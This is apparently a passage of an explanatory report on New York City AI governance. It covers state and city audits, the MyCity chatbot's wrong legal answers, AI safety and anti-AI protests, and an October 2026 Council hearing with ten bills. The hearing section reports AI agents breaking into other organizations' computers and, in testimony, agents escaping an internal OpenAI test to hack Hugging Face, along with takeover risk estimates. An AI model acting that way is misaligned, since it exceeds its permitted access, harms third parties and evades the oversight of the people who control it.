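The State Comptroller's staff reviewed what had changed by April 2026. Their follow-up, released on August 27, found that OTI had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from 2023, Smart Cities Dive reported. The recommendations were to adopt one framework for AI, identify gaps in existing policy, and adopt policies to fill them. OTI still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for checking data quality, and it had not finished defining acceptable uses or working out how to monitor accuracy and bias.

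City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that some risk assessments happened only on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, told the outlet that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns. Stoyanovich and Barocas had asked for a similar inventory seven years earlier. The auditors also found continuing disagreement about what counts as AI, although OTI had marked its "principles and definitions" as complete. OTI may have published a definition that agencies apply differently.

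OTI said that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its March 2026 list contained a record number of algorithmic tools. That answers part of the criticism, but the list is compiled from the agencies' own reports and could still have gaps.

The Council had already decided that voluntary measures were not enough. On November 25, 2025, it passed three bills together called the GUARD Act. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0 according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of agencies' tools before they go into use, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action". A companion bill requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025).

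The city had opposed an earlier version. Alex Foard, testifying for OTI in October 2024, warned that it could "unintentionally dismantle" the risk assessment work under the Action Plan and take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to a transcript on citymeetings.nyc. Other critics thought the bills were too weak. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out that they did not specify standards for using AI or criteria for auditing it. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, asked whether reviews would be quick enough for agencies and flexible enough to allow testing of low-risk tools.

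The law required the city to create the office by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. Those six people would have to cover dozens of agencies. City Hall had announced nothing further by the time of the State Comptroller's follow-up. A mayor can't abolish this office by executive order, as Adams could with the algorithms officer, but can keep it small or delay its start.

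Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, the city government's elected watchdog, added his own proposals on September 15, 2026. His report, *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), warns that sorting AI into "traditional" and "generative" kinds misses the more important question of how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Williams wants greater transparency, stronger privacy protections and public education, according to BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance*. His call for transparency overlaps with what the new office is supposed to provide.

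### How journalists tested the MyCity chatbot

The reviews above dealt mostly with policies and records, but journalists tested one city system, the MyCity chatbot, directly by asking it questions. Adams presented the chatbot, a tool for business owners on the larger MyCity website, when he announced the Action Plan in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In the launch announcement, the city promised help with "compliance with codes and regulations" and with avoiding fines.

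Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, asked the bot questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or employer might ask. They published the results with the local newsrooms THE CITY and Documented on March 29, 2024, in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The article also reports that Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, tried the bot after the reporters told her about their testing and found more errors, including the one about lockouts below.

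| Question | The bot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | State law forbids it, though employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
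| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law passed in 2020 |

The bot also answered that funeral homes could conceal their prices and that there were no limits on residential rents, although many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilized. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

The chatbot's answers varied from one attempt to the next, so asking a question once was not enough to show how reliable it was. The Markup reported a count of wrong answers for only one question. Ten of its staff separately asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer, though the bot had once given a reporter the right one. If the bot had been wrong half the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the error on this question was not a fluke.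 When Quartz repeated two of the questions, it got a correct answer on vouchers and a wrong one on tips.

The test shows that the bot made serious mistakes about basic rules. It doesn't give an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions and wrote about the failures. It also doesn't show that the advice harmed anyone, and The Markup acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on it. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for restaurants and bars, did say that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies.

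### How correct pages led to unlawful advice

Chatbots of this kind usually split the source documents into passages, search for those that seem relevant to a question, and send them with the question to a language model, which writes an answer. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia, built a small version to demonstrate the method, and it correctly answered some of the questions about landlords that the city's bot had got wrong. He told The Markup, in an interview that Nieman Lab republished, that such a bot is easy to build but that making its answers right every time is almost impossible.

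The chatbot's answer about tips, which Boing Boing (2024) printed in full, shows how it can draw a false conclusion from a reporting rule. The bot cited a city page on payroll and tip reporting and stated that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, who must report them in turn. It continued: "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion".

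The chatbot's conclusion does not follow from the rules it cited, which cover who has to report tips, not who gets to keep them. A search for passages about employers and tips would easily find that page, because it shares so many words with the question. But the page does not mention section 196-d of the state's Labor Law, which answers the question. The language model apparently wrote a confident answer from the text it had. This explanation is a reconstruction, since the city published little about how the bot worked, but it fits the wording of the answer.

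It also shows that links were a weak safeguard, since an employer who followed the bot's link would have found a real city page that did not contradict the advice.

Soma suspected that the city's documents might never have been loaded, because the bot made so many basic mistakes. The answer about tips is evidence against this, since it named a relevant city page. Soma also thought the bot was "almost never right", but a set of published errors can't show that.

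### The city's defense and its own figures

Adams kept the bot online. He conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but argued that the city had to use it in the real world to improve it. At a press conference on April 2, he said of the problems, "We're gonna fix them", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. OTI told Engadget (2024) that the bot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers".

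The city had also changed the warning on the page. In the original, the city acknowledged that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new one, it described the bot as a beta product and told users not to treat the bot's responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the bot answered yes.

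Stoyanovich, the former task force member, called the decision to leave the bot up "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Adams's argument is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are easy to spot, but weaker for legal advice, because a business owner who asks about the law usually doesn't know the answer and may learn it only from a fine or a lawsuit. Weeks earlier, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, had told a panel that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

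The city improved some of the bot's answers and appeared to restrict the questions it would take, though in March 2025 it also expanded the bot to cover general city services. The City Comptroller, an elected city auditor separate from the State Comptroller, tested the bot again later that year. In the Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025), the auditors describe asking about business trash disposal twice in the same words. The bot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It could not answer "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but did answer when the last words were in the usual order. The auditors worried that such failures would most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

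This audit also contains the closest thing to an error rate. OTI claimed that more than 95% of the bot's responses were accurate, but the auditors objected that it had left out some of the questions users asked. Counting every question, they put the August 2025 rate at between 84.8% and 92.7%, so roughly one question in fourteen to one in seven did not get an accurate answer. These figures still depend on OTI's own judgment of what was accurate, and they count a wrong answer about wages the same as one about trash collection. They also come from more than a year after The Markup's test.

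User feedback is weaker evidence of the chatbot's accuracy. Of more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, only 70 drew a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those were negative. The auditors stressed that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while OTI stressed that about 2% of all responses drew a complaint. People with a complaint may be more likely to click, and most users who got a wrong answer would have had no reason to suspect it.

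### The end of the chatbot

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, announced that month that he would end the bot, calling it "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested ending the bot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars. Building the bot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and it was unclear how much the city spent on running it. Mamdani acknowledged that the amount was tiny compared with the $12 billion budget gap he was trying to close. It was also small compared with the more than $100 million that the City Comptroller found the city had spent on MyCity as a whole.

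The bot was offline by February 4, 2026. A notice in its place said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website. OTI had told the City Comptroller's auditors that it had no plans to move the bot out of beta testing.

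## AI safety protests, testimony and the City Council's 2026 bills

New Yorkers who campaign about AI have two main worries. Some fear that people will lose control of far more advanced systems. Others object to what AI already does in classrooms, workplaces and policing. The City Council heard both worries in October 2026, when it held a ten-hour hearing on the risks of AI and considered ten bills.

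### PauseAI in New York

PauseAI, a nonprofit active in more than 14 countries, campaigns mainly on the first worry. Its British branch wants a global pause on research into the most capable AI models until people know how to build powerful AI safely, according to PauseAI (2026). No city can order a global pause, and the New York group has aimed its protests at world leaders, US politicians and AI companies.

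In February 2025 the group called a protest each day from Sunday to Tuesday to coincide with the Paris AI Action Summit. The Sunday protest was planned for the Puck Building in Manhattan, alongside 17 others around the world. According to PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, it aimed to persuade the people at the summit to "vote to enforce AI safety at an international level". The only surviving records are event notices, such as PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (TUESDAY)*, which don't give attendance figures.

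The next event was a vigil in Union Square on the evening of October 11, 2025, which GarysGuide (2025), a newsletter of tech events, also advertised. It took its name from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI. In *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, the host, Ben Fitzgerald, called for binding regulation that puts safety above profit. The event page lists 24 attendees, but this is probably a count of online registrations, which would leave out passers-by and could include people who stayed at home.

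Fitzgerald's notice also contained a mistake. It blamed tech lobbying for a ten-year moratorium on AI safety rules, but three months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

In its February notice, PauseAI NYC listed present harms, including deepfakes, discrimination, autonomous weapons and environmental damage. Its remedy is to stop the development of more powerful models, whereas the other campaigns seek to restrict particular uses.

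PauseAI also encourages people to lobby, with a web page of "action items" for New Yorkers and a tool for writing to politicians. In 2026 its US branch held a conference in Washington with a lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional offices and a protest at the Capitol, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an enthusiastic account by an attendee. It is unclear whether the New York group held any street protests of its own that year.

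### Schools, jobs and surveillance

The campaign against AI in schools won much more visible political support. On April 16, 2026, campaigners rallied in City Hall Park to ask Mayor Mamdani to pause the use of AI in classrooms. They wanted time to develop protections for the environment and for students' privacy, mental health and cognitive development. Students then gave one of City Hall's education advisers a petition and a letter in which more than 200 organizations called for a five-year national moratorium. *News from our anti-AI rally* (2026), a newsletter from Class Size Matters, an education advocacy group that took part, does not give a turnout figure.

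Class Size Matters objected partly to how the education department had produced its draft guidance. As a candidate, Mamdani had criticized Adams's "cavalier approach" to AI and promised to consult parents, teachers and students before setting guardrails. The group argued that he had not consulted them before the department released the draft, and that Google had subsidized its writing.

In June, 29 of the Council's 51 members wrote to Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, asking for an immediate pause on the rollout of AI in schools. *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools* (Fordham, 2026) reports that they thought the draft guidance failed to address the risks. Members of the coalition A.I. Moratorium for NYC Schools had also recently met Samuels. Leonie Haimson, one of the campaigners, told News 12 (2026) that they wanted "a full restart".

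In September the city's schools banned students through eighth grade from using generative AI, which met part of the campaign's demands. This is the clearest case of the city moving toward what a campaign wanted, though the rallies were only one source of pressure. A majority of the Council had asked for a pause, and the education department had run its own survey on the guidance.

The protests continued after the ban. In October, dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of the city, joined a national walkout for an "AI freeze", according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). On November 11, about 50 people rallied outside Google's Manhattan offices. They objected to AI in education and to a new Google policy of disabling search for schools that turn off its AI features, Pak (2026) reports in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i."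 policies for schools*. Pak names seven participating groups, so some may have sent only a handful of people.

Other campaigners were more concerned with jobs, political influence and surveillance. On May 15, 2026, QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC invited people to a block party in a Lower East Side park to "CLOSE OpenAI for GOOD". In their notice, *Closed AI* (2026), they accused OpenAI of trying to replace human workers, building surveillance tools for the Pentagon and spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, a local candidate for Congress. Again, the notice is the only surviving record of the event. Protesters have also targeted the New York offices of Palantir, which provides surveillance services to police, military and immigration agencies. Police arrested six people there during one June protest, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*.

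These groups could oppose the same companies as PauseAI and still want different laws. A pause on training new models would leave existing software in classrooms and police departments, and a ban on AI in classrooms would not slow the development of more powerful models.

### Why the Council held a hearing

Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled a package of AI bills on September 25, 2026, ahead of a hearing on October 5. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that the hearing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organizations' computers, including those of several federal agencies. It also followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI companies were gambling with human lives.

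The timing suggests that these events did more to prompt the bills than the street protests did. Menin announced the bills about two weeks after Coxon's resignation made the news and almost a year after the Union Square vigil. The schools campaign had probably made some Council members more receptive, since 29 had signed its main demand. But a record of who protested and what they asked for can't show whether the Council would have acted without them.

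Menin also gave a longer-standing reason, the lack of federal regulation. She once ran the agency now called DCWP, and told Gioino that the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" but hardly regulates AI. She had taught a course at Columbia University on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act.

The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the nation and the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Congress has held AI hearings for years, so the claim is true only in a narrow sense. In its own announcement, the New York City Council said more modestly that the companies would testify publicly under oath for the first time since the recent incidents.

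### What the witnesses told the Council

All 51 Council members sat together as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. The Council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, the first four companies agreed to send staff to testify under oath, and the Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI still did not attend, and Menin planned to go to court.

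Three former employees of AI companies gave the starkest warnings. Coxon testified voluntarily, at Menin's request, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, gives the main points of their testimony:

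- Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. AI now writes most of the code at these companies, he told the Council, and staff no longer check it very carefully.
- Kokotajlo called the companies' ability to detect misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, poor and getting worse. He gave the example of agents that escaped onto the internet during an internal OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI took days to find out.
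- Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also described sending 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, in an attempt to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

The two estimates are personal judgments that no test of current systems could confirm. The witnesses' accounts of their own workplaces are better evidence. Coxon had just left Anthropic, and Turner was describing a document he wrote himself. Kokotajlo, however, had left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so he did not witness it.

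The companies' representatives told the Council that they were focused on safety and that their systems were already improving people's lives. They were open to some of the Council's proposals, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Menin then asked each of them to quantify AI's worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

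Dwyer also argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control, a stricter standard than any of the percentages she mentioned. But the company that wants to train the model would also judge whether its case was strong enough. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group that also testified, none of the representatives could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe. Such insurance would have required an outside insurer to put a price on the risk.

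### What local groups told the Council

The hearing lasted ten hours and eight minutes and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director spoke at the hearing, has published the full transcript. Press coverage focused on the former employees and the companies, so it is unclear whether PauseAI NYC testified.

Before the hearing began, members of the Democratic Socialists of America objected to it in *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the DSA Tech Action Working Group's guide for people who wanted to testify. They complained that Menin had given the companies "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology" and then introduced weak bills. They urged New Yorkers to attend a rally and to testify about harms they were already experiencing, such as facial recognition, higher electricity bills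 from data centers, software that sets prices using personal data, and AI in schools. They also mentioned résumé-screening software, the subject of Local Law 144.

The complaint that the hearing gave the companies a prominent place was only partly right. It did, but they also had to answer questions under oath, and their harshest critics were on the program too.

EPIC's lawyer, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, also urged the Council to address the harms AI is already causing New Yorkers. EPIC considered the former employees' warnings increasingly urgent as companies build systems with wider effects on privacy, security and safety, whereas the Democratic Socialists treated those warnings as a distraction. Union leaders testified as well, and WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026) presented the hearing as a step toward protecting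 workers.

### The ten bills

The Council considered Introductions 161, 504 and 2599 to 2606. Jeff Tomkowitz of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that had defended hiring software in 2023, gave the most detailed response. The table uses the grouping of bills in Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

| Introductions | What they would do | The Chamber's position |
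|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system | Limit it to high-risk uses, and require a risk assessment and documentation instead of approval |
| 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and require disclosures about AI | They could cover ordinary customer-service tools and business messages |
| 2600 and 2605 | Let people sue, and pay whistleblowers | Opposed |
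| 2601 and 504 | Require reports of AI incidents, and restrict deceptive deepfakes | Supports the aims, but wants more time to verify incidents and a narrow deepfake rule |
| 2604, 2606 and 161 | Apparently, plan for AI emergencies and protect workers who report safety concerns | Supports both aims |

The last row is an inference. The Chamber supports emergency planning and protection for workers without giving bill numbers, and these three are the only bills it does not discuss by number.

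Introduction 2602 would go further than Local Law 144, which sets no pass mark. The new bill would bar companies from selling an AI system in the city until an outside body had validated it. The package would also require a kill switch to shut the system down, according to Gioino.

The two bills the Chamber opposes outright deal with enforcement. One would give whistleblowers part of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes it as a pilot and the first program of its kind in the nation. The other would let New Yorkers sue an AI company for harm from a jailbroken tool, meaning one that someone has tricked into ignoring its safeguards. The Chamber argues that these provisions would encourage speculative lawsuits without necessarily making anyone safer.

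The hiring law's history is a reason to take both ideas seriously. That law gave applicants no new right to sue, and DCWP relied on their complaints, which turned up almost nothing. An employee can notice a violation much more easily than an applicant can, and a share of the fine would give the employee a reason to risk reporting it.

The same history supports one of the Chamber's objections. Tomkowitz argues that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards nobody has written yet. That happened with Local Law 144, whose rules DCWP finished late. Validating AI systems in general would be much harder than calculating impact ratios, because the validator would first have to decide which dangers to test for.

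The Chamber also objects that the bills define terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they would cover routine software along with the most powerful systems. This is a reasonable criticism of Introduction 2602, which, by the Chamber's account, does not adequately distinguish between levels of risk. It is less convincing for customer-service chatbots, given the MyCity chatbot's errors.

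Finally, the Chamber questions whether the city needs its own rules now that New York State has passed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. It warns that separate city rules could conflict with state and federal ones and discourage investment. When Menin announced the package, before the Chamber raised these objections, she told Gioino that the city wanted to remain "the AI capital of the world" and that regulation would help by giving people faith in the products. Her remarks address the general objection but not which bills would add something to state law.

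The Chamber considers the package too expansive because of how many products the bills would cover, while the Democratic Socialists consider it weak because of how few present harms it would prevent. A validation rule, for example, could apply to almost every AI product and still do nothing about electricity bills. The Democratic Socialists' criticism is not entirely fair, though, because the deepfake bill may restrict AI-generated explicit images, which were on their own list of harms.

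Any bill that passes could also face opposition from the federal government. President Trump has created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and Gioino reports that Colorado, the task force's first target, gutted its law five weeks after being sued. All ten bills were still pending when the Chamber posted its testimony on October 26, and the Council does not appear to have voted on any by early December 2026.
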